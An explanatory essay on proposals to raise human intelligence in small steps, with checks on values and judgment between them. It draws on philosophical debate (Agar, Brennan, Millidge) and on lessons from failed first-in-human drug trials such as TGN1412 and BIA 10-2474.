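# Raising human intelligence in small steps, with checks on values and judgment between them

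## What the proposal is and who has made it

Cognitive enhancement means improving the mind's core capacities, such as attention, memory and reasoning. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) count schooling, caffeine and the World Wide Web as examples, alongside drugs, implants and genetic engineering. Biomedical methods were weak at the time, typically improving performance on some laboratory task by 10 to 20 per cent, and nobody knew how much of that gain carried over into ordinary work.

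Staged enhancement is a proposal to raise human cognitive ability substantially but slowly, in a series of small steps, with a check on people's values and judgment before each further step. No such programme exists. The fullest published version of the proposal is in a 2023 philosophy paper, and shorter arguments for slow enhancement have come out of the debate over advanced AI.

### Why people worried about AI want more capable humans

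Some researchers expect companies to build AI systems far more capable than people, and doubt that anyone knows how to give such systems goals that are safe for humans. How to do this is called the alignment problem. Enhancing human intelligence is meant to produce people who could solve it.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, starts from the claim that a mistake with superhuman AI could kill everyone. People would therefore have to get the theory right beforehand instead of learning by trial and error, and in Benson-Tilsen's view humanity doesn't have enough of the ideas it needs or the brainpower to find them. Raising human intelligence could also help less directly. If millions of very able people were already curing cancer and ageing, the main public argument for building superhuman AI would be much weaker.

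A common objection is that the world lacks wisdom, not IQ. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgment and wisdom are themselves hard cognitive tasks, so more brainpower should help with them too. That may be true. Bostrom and Roache cite experiments in which people with higher cognitive ability cooperated more often and seemed to give more weight to the future. But these experiments compared different people, so they don't show how one person's conduct would change if that person's ability increased. Nobody has evidence on that for increases of the size under discussion.

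### The worry about values

A change in ability may also change what a person cares about. Beren Millidge states this fear most strongly in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), which considers a programme that selects and edits embryos until the children's IQs far exceed any living person's, possibly reaching the 300s. Society would soon depend on these people's decisions. Millidge sees little reason to trust them, because humans have selfish drives, clever sociopaths can hide their intentions for years, and power tends to corrupt people who began decently.

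On this account, enhanced humans would be harder to study and correct than AI systems. Developers can inspect an AI system's internal workings, copy it, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, none of which is possible with a brain. Researchers who experiment on embryos must also wait about 20 years to see the adult result. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of an enhanced group turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, and finds no decent answer.

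Much of this depends on the size of the jump. Five extra IQ points would not create a class of people whom no one else could understand or restrain. But even a small step cannot be undone, so a check on enhanced people can only govern whether the change goes any further.

### The basic loop

The procedure that follows from this has four parts:

1. A group of people receives one increase in ability. This is a step.
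2. Everyone waits for the effects to show.
3. Examiners look at the group's values, meaning what its members care about and would act to bring about, and at their judgment, meaning how well they weigh evidence, risk and other people's interests.
4. Someone allows the next step, delays it or refuses it.

The checkpoint is the pause for the examination and the decision. If the answer is yes, the next step starts from the level just reached, and the process repeats. Each level is called a stage, and stage 0 is the unenhanced starting point. Drift is any change in values or judgment from a single step, and divergence is the total difference from stage 0 after several steps.

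As an illustration, a programme might have ten steps of five IQ points each, with 50 people at each stage, though nobody has proposed these figures. IQ scores are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group, of 15. Each step is a third of an SD, and all ten add up to 50 points, or 3.3 SD. A group that began at an average of 100 would average 150 at stage 10, a score that roughly one person in 2,300 reaches today.

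People in that group would be very able, but they would not be a new kind of being. The starting point matters a great deal, because a programme that began with people who score 145 would end at 195, where IQ tests stop being informative and there are almost no humans to compare them with.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Philosophers were arguing about large and small enhancements well before people debating AI took up the subject. Nicholas Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) defends some moderate enhancement and rejects all radical enhancement. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar distinguishes the two by their results, not their methods. Moderate enhancement raises an ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for humans, while radical enhancement raises it far beyond that, as with a person who lives a thousand years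 or thinks a thousand times faster.

*Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Danaher, 2014) reconstructs Agar's central argument, which concerns identity and values, in three steps. First, people's memories of their own lives are crucial to who they are. Second, remembering is a kind of rebuilding that draws on the mental resources a person has at the time. Third, radical enhancement may alter those resources so much that a person's earlier life no longer seems to matter to them, even if they can still recall the facts of it.

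Agar illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over. The victims keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values. They are entirely content with the change and try to recruit others. Davies discusses the same problem in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, where he says people might lose something they had valued and not mind, because they no longer held the values that would have made them mind. Because of this danger, Agar holds that people should judge radical enhancement by their current values, not the ones they would have afterwards.

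The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had made an opposing argument, which Danaher also describes. Children lose many of their interests when they grow up, and almost all adults are glad they did, so Bostrom and Ord ask why a second growing-up should be any worse. Agar answers that adulthood is when a person can make final plans for their life. An adult who expects radical enhancement gives up that ability and becomes a child again, because a wiser later self may overrule their plans. Human children have parents who know what adulthood is like, but the first posthumans would have nobody to guide them in that way. This second childhood would also never end if people at each stage of enhancement expected another.

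Danaher thinks the definition of adulthood is close to rigged, since it includes the idea that no later stage should have authority over an adult's plans. That seems right. The point about guides is also weak, since later candidates could get guidance from the people who went first.

Two more of Agar's arguments concern people who are not enhanced. The first is that radically enhanced "post-persons" might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, just as a person has a higher status than a sheep, and a sheep has some while a rock has none. Post-persons might then be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for important ends, much as people now use animals in medical research. The second is that ordinary people could no longer follow the reasoning behind scientific results and would have to accept them on authority.

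The Notre Dame reviewer fairly complains that much of this is speculative psychology. Enhancement might just as well strengthen the memories that hold a life together. But one part of Agar's case does not depend on any forecast. If a change in ability alters someone's values, that person's later approval is poor evidence that the change was good. Any check based on asking enhanced people whether they are happy with the result has this problem.

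Danaher also asked why the change could not come gradually, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar replied within a week in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). He grants that an abrupt change is more frightening, but notes that people rightly try to prevent dementia even though its onset is often gradual. The comparison assumes that becoming posthuman would be a loss by present standards, which is the point in dispute. It does show that a gradual approach cannot make a bad outcome acceptable. Agar allows an exception, writing that people should go ahead and have posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

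### Brennan's weak transhumanism

Nine years after that exchange, Cian Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023) made the gradual route a position of its own. Brennan shares the aim of transhumanism, the movement for radical human enhancement, but would pursue it gradually.

On Brennan's reading, Agar's arguments all concern an unenhanced adult who receives an enormous increase in ability. They count against a radically enhancing *effect*, meaning a huge change within one person's life, but not against a high level of ability that humanity reaches over many generations. If a society adopted moderate enhancements and kept its values, its people's sense of who they are and their equal moral standing, the new abilities would become normal after a time. That society could then enhance itself moderately again, and so could its descendants. Eventually one more moderate enhancement would produce people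 whom we would call radically enhanced, although nobody living at the time would see them that way.

A child born late in this process would need every earlier enhancement plus the new one, and for that child the whole package could be radical. Brennan addresses this problem with three caveats. The effects of any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline. Assessors must measure that baseline at age two or later. And people must receive some of the enhancements before birth or in their early years, so that the rest do not amount to a radical change.

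Age two was chosen because a big change at that point destroys very little that the person would otherwise have kept. A child of that age has only a rudimentary identity and does not yet value science or human achievement in the way that concerns Agar. Adults, on average, remember nothing from before their third birthday.

The caveats make the baseline move with each generation. In the ten-step example, if a child receives the first four steps before birth, the child's baseline is already 20 points above stage 0. If a fifth step later in life adds five points, Brennan's rule counts only those five, though the person is now 25 points above stage 0. Children of the next generation can receive all five steps before birth, and their baseline would then be 25 points above stage 0. Strictly, Brennan compares people with their own early childhood, not with the previous generation. In practice, the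 comparison works like a moving reference, which compares each stage only with the one before it. A fixed reference would compare every stage with stage 0.

The baseline has a further limit, which Brennan does not discuss. It is taken at age two because values have hardly formed by then, so it can measure ability but cannot reveal a change in values. The caveats protect a person from losing values already held. Millidge's concern is a separate one, whether the values such children go on to form will be good.

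Brennan adds that society should debate and decide democratically before each new round whether to continue, and that any generation could end the project. If only a radical enhancement were available at some stage, society would have to refuse it. Groups that refuse enhancement altogether, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, could not veto the choice for everyone else. If some of their members later wanted to catch up, Brennan would allow them a radical enhancement case by case, with safeguards comparable to those for legal voluntary euthanasia.

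Brennan acknowledges that transhumanists alive today would probably gain nothing from so slow a programme, and that it might never reach its goal. Brennan also discusses the risk of sudden tipping points and the vagueness of the word "radical", but gives less of an answer to the dementia point. Brennan concedes that people at the end of the process might no longer relate to their unenhanced ancestors, and describes this as the downside of progress that humanity has chosen. Someone who judges by present values, as Agar does, has no reason to be satisfied with that answer.

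### The case from the AI debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Their more urgent purpose is to produce people who can tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that is plausible but wrong. On the If Anyone Builds It page *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell false knowledge from true and so kept fooling themselves. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

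That claim is more about judgment than raw ability, and it is a guess. Einstein and von Neumann show that rare people can get very far by thought alone, but not that somewhat more able people would be free of overconfidence. If the purpose is this kind of calibration, a programme would have to test for it directly, because it could not be inferred from an IQ score.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry much less than Millidge about values. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" because enhanced people would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and they ask only for modest increases in intelligence. Millidge rejects this premise, arguing that the moral values people most want to pass on come mainly through culture and language and often run against innate drives. He adds that these values have changed so much that many past societies would regard ours as a moral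 decline.

The two sides are partly talking about different sizes of change. A shared brain architecture is a good reason to expect little drift in values from one modest step, but a weaker reason to expect little from a long series. Millidge's history of shifting values is a reason to worry about a long series.

The If Anyone Builds It plan also requires work on superhuman AI to stop first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the If Anyone Builds It call for collaborators, adds that smarter people could lower the risk even without solving alignment, for instance by designing better treaties.

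KH, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, answered Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. KH wants humanity to improve its own abilities rather than build AIs smarter than humans for at least the next hundred years. KH argues that biological improvement would be slow compared with human thought, so people could think more about each step, and governments, which work at human speed, would have a better chance of legislating for it. KH also thinks voters, politicians and researchers would start with sounder intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a population of AIs.

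KH's other main argument is that similar beings have similar values. If values vary fairly smoothly with a being's make-up, and humans now have fairly good values, then slightly modified humans will too. This works well for one step. But if smoothness guarantees only that a five-point step moves values by at most *d*, ten such steps could move them by as much as 10*d*, which is also the most the assumption allows for a single 50-point jump. Smoothness by itself therefore gives the slow route no advantage at the end point. Any advantage has to come from what people do in the pauses, so the argument again depends on pace. Slow change gives people time to think, but somebody still has to look at the results and have the power to stop.

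### Who asks for checks

Of these writers, only Brennan includes a decision at every stage. Brennan calls for long intervals between rounds, with one round per generation, and for scientific supervision throughout. It must always remain possible to withdraw, and evidence that enhancement was leaving humanity worse off would be a reason to do so. Brennan would take it as a sign that a step was too large if it radically enhanced too many of the people who received it, but would count a few such cases as individual reactions of the kind that doctors see with any treatment.

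Brennan does not say how many is too many, name a test of values or judgment, or set the largest difference that a checkpoint would allow. Brennan also leaves open who would take part in the decision, and defers the roles of governments, scientists, the most enhanced and the unenhanced to other work. The most detailed examination in the proposal is a full assessment of physical and psychological health, together with a consent process, and it applies only to people who are catching up.

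Yudkowsky and Soares favour gradual change with good precautions at the outset. They expect the human problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic to begin with, if their intelligence rises "only slowly", and if they work in a well-designed institution with sound incentives. The call for collaborators adds that humans have some chance of recognising which other humans are kind. These precautions amount to careful selection and supervision, but Yudkowsky and Soares name no examination between one increase and the next. Selection happens before an increase, so it cannot detect a change that the increase causes.

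KH favours slow change and says some aspects need great care and regulation, but describes no checks. Benson-Tilsen argues for more intelligence without proposing any checks. Danaher asked only whether a gradual transition was possible.

Millidge, who does not advocate enhancement, comes closer to the idea than they do. He notes that after the first enhanced children were born, people would have 10 to 20 years to watch how they behave and prepare for the rest. He does not propose making later births wait for the findings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a scheme with checks between successive enhancements, but it is for emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains.

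## Setting the size of a step and the wait after it

The method determines how small a step can be and how long examiners must wait before its effect on values could show. Benson-Tilsen (2024) compares the main candidate methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and guesses at the gain from each, but warns that the numbers in the summary are made up. The table below uses those guesses where nothing better exists. The waiting times are rough estimates based on how each method works, because nobody has measured them.

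| Method | Plausible gain | Time until an effect on values could show | Where the technology stands in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Small, and mostly on single laboratory tasks | Weeks to months | Stimulants are in wide medical use; no drug is known to add five IQ points |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Months to years | Small trials in people with paralysis; fewer than 10,000 connections per device |
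| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 points at the very most | A year or more | No attempt to raise intelligence; no good way to reach enough brain cells |
| Choosing among embryos once | About 3 to 6 points | About 20 years | On sale, and a few companies predict IQ |
| Editing embryos, or selecting over many rounds | About 50 points in theory | About 20 years | No laboratory can yet do this and produce a healthy child |
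| Brain emulation | No known limit | Soon after the emulation first runs | No emulation of any mammal's brain; a full wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain since 2024 |

Drugs are easy to stop, but their effect on intelligence is weak. Benson-Tilsen dismisses them, along with brain training and better sleep, as "weaksauce". A programme limited to drugs would probably never complete its first five-point step.

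Implants might do more. Benson-Tilsen's preferred design would wire together distant parts of one brain, on the theory that thinking depends heavily on fast long-range connections. A large effect would probably need more than a million connections, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. The American company Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and the company said in September 2025 that twelve people, all with severe paralysis, had received it.

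There is already some evidence that an implant can alter character. Brennan discusses deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients acquire new dispositions, feel unlike themselves and wonder whether they or the device is responsible. Friends and family sometimes notice too. Brennan thinks people seeking enhancement would cope better, because they would want and expect a mental change. That may spare them distress, but the change could still be for the worse.

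Editing genes in an adult brain is limited by the fact that the brain has already grown. Some periods of learning are over, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and many cells would never receive the edit. Benson-Tilsen therefore puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 standard deviations. Doctors in Philadelphia reported in May 2025 that they had treated a baby with a gene editor designed for his rare mutation, but they targeted his liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

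Published figures allow an estimate of the gain from choosing among embryos. Benson-Tilsen cites a score, built from many genetic variants, that explains about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which is a correlation of 0.35. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do, so the spread in intelligence that the score predicts among them is about 0.35 ÷ √2, or 0.24 SD. The highest-scoring of ten embryos should lie about 1.54 of those spreads above the average, a gain of 0.38 SD, or just under six IQ points. The real gain is probably smaller, because such scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. One round of choosing among embryos is therefore about the size of one step in the ten-step example.

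Emulation would have the shortest wait, since operators could run the same mind many times in tests. Benson-Tilsen also thinks it carries the greatest danger of distorting values. The deeper structures of the brain matter most to what people want, and they are more varied and harder to model than the cortex. Engineers would fill the gaps in the model by trial and error, keeping whatever seemed to work.

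### Why iterated selection leaves no room for a checkpoint

Clinics now select embryos once per child. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the process many times before anyone was born, and each round would be a new generation in the genetic sense. Technicians would turn stem cells from two high-scoring embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose the best for the next round.

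Benson-Tilsen describes a version in which technicians would repeatedly trigger meiosis in cells in a dish and keep the best-scoring cells each time. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles chromosomes when eggs and sperm form. If someone develops the technique, Benson-Tilsen estimates that it could raise the genetic score by more than 10 SD in a few months for roughly $100,000. The score is only a partial guide to intelligence, so Benson-Tilsen counts a third of that as a gain in intelligence, about 3.3 SD or 50 IQ points.

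That is the whole ten-step example in one laboratory run. Examiners could not check values or judgment between rounds, because a cell has neither. Technicians could read its genome and calculate other scores, such as the risk of psychiatric illness, but these would be forecasts based on studies of ordinary people, and the genome would be far outside the range those studies covered. The first person examiners could talk to would be 50 points above stage 0.

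People could still use the technology in stages if they chose to stop early. By Benson-Tilsen's conversion, a gain of five IQ points needs only 1 SD of selection on the score. The programme would select that much, then wait 20 years for the children to be born and grow up before selecting further. Throughout the wait, its staff would have equipment that could do ten times as much in a few months. The technology itself would not keep the steps small, so someone would have to enforce a rule.

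A cell needs the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active, before it can develop into a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen calls producing that state the main bottleneck. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs with DNA from skin cells, but the embryos that grew from them had abnormal chromosomes.

In the *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people 7 SD above the average and does not propose small steps to get there. Benson-Tilsen thinks going further would add needless risk. Seven SD is 105 IQ points, or 21 steps of five points. If each step required a 20-year wait, the 21 steps would take 420 years.

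### How long the ten-step example takes

Ten steps take about 10 years if the method works on adults and examiners wait one year after each step, but about 200 years if each group must grow up before anyone can judge it.

In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, one reader expected that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood with few problems before anyone tried larger changes. The reader estimated that even a gain of 20 to 30 points would therefore take about 50 years, but called this a wild guess. Benson-Tilsen answered that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technique within 5 to 10 years, after which the children would have to grow up. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the reader's extra generation, which is in effect one checkpoint. Whether people think there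 is time for that checkpoint depends on how soon they expect advanced AI to arrive.

A programme could finish sooner by overlapping its groups. If it started a new one every five years, the tenth group would start in year 45 and reach adulthood in year 65, so the whole programme would take a third of the time. But when the first group turned 20, the next three would be 15, 10 and 5 years old. Examiners deciding whether to create the fifth group would have seen adults only from the first, four steps below. If those adults had turned out badly, three groups of children with larger enhancements would already be alive.

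The overlap therefore removes most of the protection the checkpoints were meant to provide. A 65-year programme that checks each group in adulthood, after three more groups have been born, still has the drawbacks of waiting. Effective checkpoints require either a method whose effects show quickly or a programme that lasts for centuries.

### How drug trials choose a dose

Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time also have to raise the dose in steps without knowing where harm begins. Toxicologists first look for the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals and convert it into a human equivalent. Doctors then start far below that dose. For drugs made from biological molecules, the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends that investigators also estimate the lowest dose likely to have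 any effect.

Enhancement has no equivalent of this first stage. An animal study cannot show what five extra IQ points would do to a person's values. The closest substitute is studying people who already score five points higher than others, but they have not had their intelligence raised.

Once a starting dose is chosen, researchers in a careful trial give it to one person before the rest. The working party calls the time between people the "proper interval". It should last at least until the drug reaches its highest concentration in the blood, and preferably until the concentration has fallen again without an adverse reaction. These waits lengthen the trial. Treating 12 people one at a time requires 11 intervals, while treating them in six pairs, each with one person on the drug and one on a placebo, requires only five.

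In the ten-step example, treating one adult a year ahead of the other 49 at each step would increase the total time from 10 years to 20. If the method works on embryos and the first child has to grow up before the others are born, the total increases from 200 years to 400.

The trial must then decide when to raise the dose. Cancer trials often use the 3+3 rule:

1. Doctors treat three patients at one dose and watch them for a fixed period, typically a few weeks.
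2. If none has a serious side effect, the next three patients receive a higher dose.
3. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose goes up only if all three of them are free of serious side effects.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the increases stop, and doctors usually fall back to the dose below.

Let *p* be the true chance that a patient has a serious side effect at some dose. The rule lets the dose rise if none of the first three patients has one, and the probability of this is (1 − *p*)³. It also lets the dose rise if exactly one of the first three does and none of the next three does, and the probability of this is 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³. For a side effect that harms 10 per cent of patients, these probabilities are 73 and 18 per cent, so the rule lets the dose rise 91 per cent of the time.

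| True rate of harm | None of 3 people affected | The 3+3 rule allows a higher dose | None of 50 people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 5% | 86% | 97% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 91% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 49% | Almost never |

Cancer doctors accept these odds because their patients are gravely ill and too low a dose may not help them. The rule is meant to find a dose near the highest that patients can tolerate. Healthy people who volunteer for enhancement have no such reason to go near that limit.

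A group of 50 is much more likely than a group of three to reveal a problem. Millidge worried that a tenth of an enhanced group might be brilliant sociopaths. At that rate, a group of three would include none 73 per cent of the time, while a group of 50 would include none about one time in 200. But the table assumes that examiners recognise every case. If these people hid their intentions and examiners caught only one in five of them, the rate of detected cases would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and 36 per cent of the time examiners would find none in a group of 50.

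Even if the examiners miss nothing, finding no harm in 50 people rules out only rates of harm above about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At a rate of 6 per cent, a programme that later enhanced a million people would harm 60,000 of them.

### TGN1412 and the gap between people

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly stimulated immune cells called T cells. On 13 March 2006 eight healthy men took part in its first human trial, at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two saline. Hospital doctors who took over the men's care, and had no part in running the trial, describe what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006).

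Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and spaced the men ten minutes apart. Five of the six men on the drug developed a severe headache, after a median of 60 minutes and no sooner than 50. All six had back pain within 95 minutes. Staff gave the sixth dose of the drug at 9 a.m., so almost everyone had been treated before the first man could have felt anything wrong.

Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived.

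The trial was to give four doses, from 0.1 to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, to successive groups of eight, with at least 14 days of observation after each group. The wait after the first group could protect only people dosed later. The Royal Statistical Society working party notes that the sponsor had acknowledged the drug might release a flood of inflammatory signals, though it rated the risk as low. In monkeys, some of those signals had peaked about two hours after the dose, yet the plan was to treat eight people within two hours. The first blood results also came from an off-site laboratory, too late to guide treatment.

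The working party found no compelling reason to treat people together in such a trial, apart from speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government expert group similarly wanted the first dose of a high-risk drug to go to one person, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else received it.

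The lesson is to stagger people as well as doses. The harm came at the lowest planned dose, so making the later steps smaller would not have helped. Waiting two hours between the first man and the next would probably have limited the harm to one man.

For enhancement, this argues against giving a step to all 50 people at once. Giving it to one person first can reveal a disaster, such as a psychosis or a collapse of ordinary self-control. Detecting a modest shift in values still requires the other 49, because people's values vary and change for many other reasons.

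### BIA 10-2474 and the missing warning

The trial that failed in Rennes in January 2016 was different because its early results were good. It tested BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The French medicines agency, ANSM, asked a group of outside specialists to examine the trial, and ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) describes the design.

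The first part tested single doses in eight groups of eight people, with six in each group on the drug and two on a placebo. The dose rose from 0.25 mg in the first group to 100 mg in the last. The starting dose was about 1/400th of the highest dose that the animal results seemed to allow. In each group, one person on the drug and one on a placebo were dosed before the other six. This part met the standard that the TGN1412 trial had missed.

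The second part tested daily doses for ten days, again with six people per group on the drug. The doses were 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg, and then 50 mg. By then, 84 volunteers had taken the drug without a severe adverse event, according to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016).

The 50 mg group started on 6 January, 19 days after the previous group had finished. On the evening of the fifth day one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The trial centre did not at first suspect the drug, and staff gave the other five their sixth dose at eight the next morning, before the first man's brain scan results arrived. All five were in hospital by 15 January. Kerbrat and colleagues found damage deep in the brain. Three patients had severe problems with movement and memory, and one became brain dead and died.

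The earlier results had given almost no hint of this. Pooled data from the 84 volunteers would have put the risk of severe harm below about 3.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In the next group, all six people on the drug went to hospital. The estimate was useless because pooling the results treated every dose as equally dangerous.

The total amount of drug did not look alarming either. A volunteer in the 20 mg group took 200 mg over ten days, and the first man to fall ill in the 50 mg group had taken 250 mg over five. Other people had taken 100 mg at once without severe harm. Blood levels of the drug also rose in proportion to the dose, so they gave no sign of a sudden change.

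The ANSM committee noticed that FAAH, the drug's target, went from working normally to being almost completely blocked over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. In the volunteers, 5 mg blocked nearly all of it, although the estimate from animal studies was 10 to 40 mg. The later groups therefore received several times the dose needed for the intended effect. The drug was much less selective than its competitors, so the committee suspected, but did not prove, that the excess had acted on other enzymes in the brain.

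Parts of the schedule made matters worse. In the second part, the dose had doubled at each step until the move from 20 to 50 mg, a factor of two and a half. The blood measurements used to approve the 50 mg dose came from the 10 mg group, two levels below. The protocol required the trial to stop only if four of the eight people in a group had severe reactions. One man being in hospital did not meet that threshold, and the other five took another dose.

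A programme that overlapped its groups would have the same delay in information on a much larger scale. It would approve the fifth step based on evidence from adults in the first.

The Rennes trial shows that harm can appear suddenly once a dose passes a threshold. A run of harmless steps is evidence that the next one will be safe only if effects grow smoothly. An enhancement programme should therefore not take bigger steps after a run of successes, though people would be tempted to. It should also check at each step whether the last increase added to the intended benefit. In Rennes the drug's main effect had levelled off at a tenth of the dose that caused the injuries, which was a reason to stop raising the dose even without any sign of harm.

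A threshold may be especially hard to notice when steps are measured in IQ points. The scale ranks people against each other, so equal steps in points need not be equal changes in what a brain does. Nobody knows whether a rise from 100 to 105 would affect values in the same way as a rise from 145 to 150.

### Fialuridine and effects that come late

Fialuridine was a promising drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Courses of two and four weeks had seemed safe enough to justify a longer one. In 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began a trial in which 15 patients were to take it daily for 24 weeks. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues described the outcome in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995.

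In the 13th week one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but several patients kept getting worse. Seven had severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants. McKenzie and colleagues thought the drug had probably damaged the patients' mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Cells can live with such damage for some time before they fail.

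If each check had come after four weeks, every group would have passed, so spacing out the doses or the people would not have prevented this. The wait has to be longer than the slowest serious effect takes to appear.

The animal studies of BIA 10-2474 show the same thing on a smaller scale. The ANSM committee lists the highest daily dose that caused no visible harm in each species, and in all four it was lower over three months than over four weeks. It fell from 100 to 25 mg per kilogram in mice, from 30 to 10 in rats, from 50 to 20 in dogs and from 100 to 75 in monkeys.

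This lesson is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows in advance what the slowest effect will be. Investigators testing a drug can reason from how long it stays in the body, though even that would have failed in the fialuridine trial, where the damage continued after the doses stopped. They have no similar guide for changes in values. Someone whose ability has risen may take a more demanding job, lose touch with old friends, or come to believe that other people's advice is no longer worth having. These changes take years, and some might appear only when the person first has real power over others.

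A one-year wait is therefore too short to detect anything except abrupt changes. Five years would be easier to defend for adults and would bring the ten-step example to 50 years. If a small lead group went first at every step and also waited five years, the total would be 100 years. These figures are judgments, and better evidence on how quickly values settle after a change in ability could raise or lower them.

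Examiners could keep watching the early groups while later steps went ahead. This would add no delay, and they would eventually catch slow effects. But some findings would arrive after other people had taken further steps. Slow effects could also add up from one step to the next.

### The tipping-point objection

Small steps look safe because a small cause usually has a small effect. The tipping-point objection is that, at some unknown level of ability, one more moderate enhancement might cause a radical change. Brennan considers two forms of this objection.

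One worry is that the enhancements could set off a runaway increase in intelligence, with each improvement helping people find the next. Brennan thinks this worry applies mainly to AI. Biological brains face physical limits, and Brennan, following the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, doubts that they could take part in such an increase unless people first uploaded their minds to computers. Brennan's programme would already have ruled out uploading, because it would be a radical enhancement.

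That answer addresses an intelligence explosion inside the brain. It is weaker against a slower process in which enhanced scientists invent better methods of enhancement. Their brains would remain limited, but the next available step could become larger and cheaper each time. A programme could still refuse the larger step, but the limit on step size would then depend on its rules again.

The other form is an analogy with climate change. Greenhouse gases build up gradually, but beyond certain points they may cause abrupt and irreversible changes. Repeated enhancement might carry humanity past a similar point that nobody has identified. Brennan accepts that this could happen but replies that enhancement would be easier to stop. Emissions continue every hour because whole economies depend on the activities that produce them. Enhancement would pause for a generation after each supervised round,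 and people could withdraw. The rounds would be so far apart, Brennan adds, that society would not come to rely on them. Brennan concludes that the risk remains but is low and much easier to manage than climate change.

It is fair to claim that the risk would be easier to manage, but it does not follow that the risk is low. Pauses give people a chance to act on a warning, but there was no warning in the Rennes trial, despite its pauses, supervision and approval before each new dose. If a tipping point gives no sign before people reach it, then however long they wait between steps, they will learn only that they have not reached it yet.

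Small steps still limit the damage. If a threshold lay 32 points above stage 0, a single jump of 50 points would overshoot it by 18. In the ten-step example, the seventh step would overshoot it by three, with 50 people affected, and the next check might find the problem. This is a good reason to prefer small steps, but it depends on keeping the group small too. Brennan's rounds would raise a whole society at once, except for those who declined. That would repeat the mistake in the TGN1412 trial, this time with a whole generation instead of six men, because the long wait would protect only their descendants. Each round needs a lead group, and the rest of society would have to wait for its results.

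The generation-long interval would guard best against delayed harm of the kind seen in the fialuridine case. Twenty years or more would reveal most slow effects, including many that a five-year wait would miss. It might not reveal those that appear only when enhanced people reach middle age and run large institutions. By then society might depend on enhanced people, as Millidge expects, and withdrawing from the next round would not end that dependence.

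## Deciding what each check should measure

Five years after a step, people will have changed their minds about many things, as anyone does in five years. A person may hold a new opinion because she has learned something, now cares about different things, or has become worse at weighing evidence. The opinion looks the same in all three cases, so examiners have to find out how she reached it.

### One changed answer, three possible causes

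Suppose a volunteer says before her step that health authorities should never detain people with tuberculosis who refuse treatment, and says afterwards that they should.

She may have read the research and raised her estimate of how many people each untreated patient infects from one a year to ten. In that case, she cares about the patients' freedom as much as before but now thinks it puts other people at greater risk. Or her estimate may still be one, and she may care less about the freedom of uncooperative patients. Or she may have arrived at ten by reading about one dreadful outbreak, assuming it was typical and looking no further.

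An examiner could ask, "Suppose each patient infected only one other person a year. Should the authorities still detain them?" If she returns to her old answer, her values have probably stayed the same and the new estimate changed her mind. If she would detain them anyway, her values have changed. To help tell whether she learned something or only became frightened, the examiner would then ask where her estimate came from, how sure she is of it and what would make her revise it.

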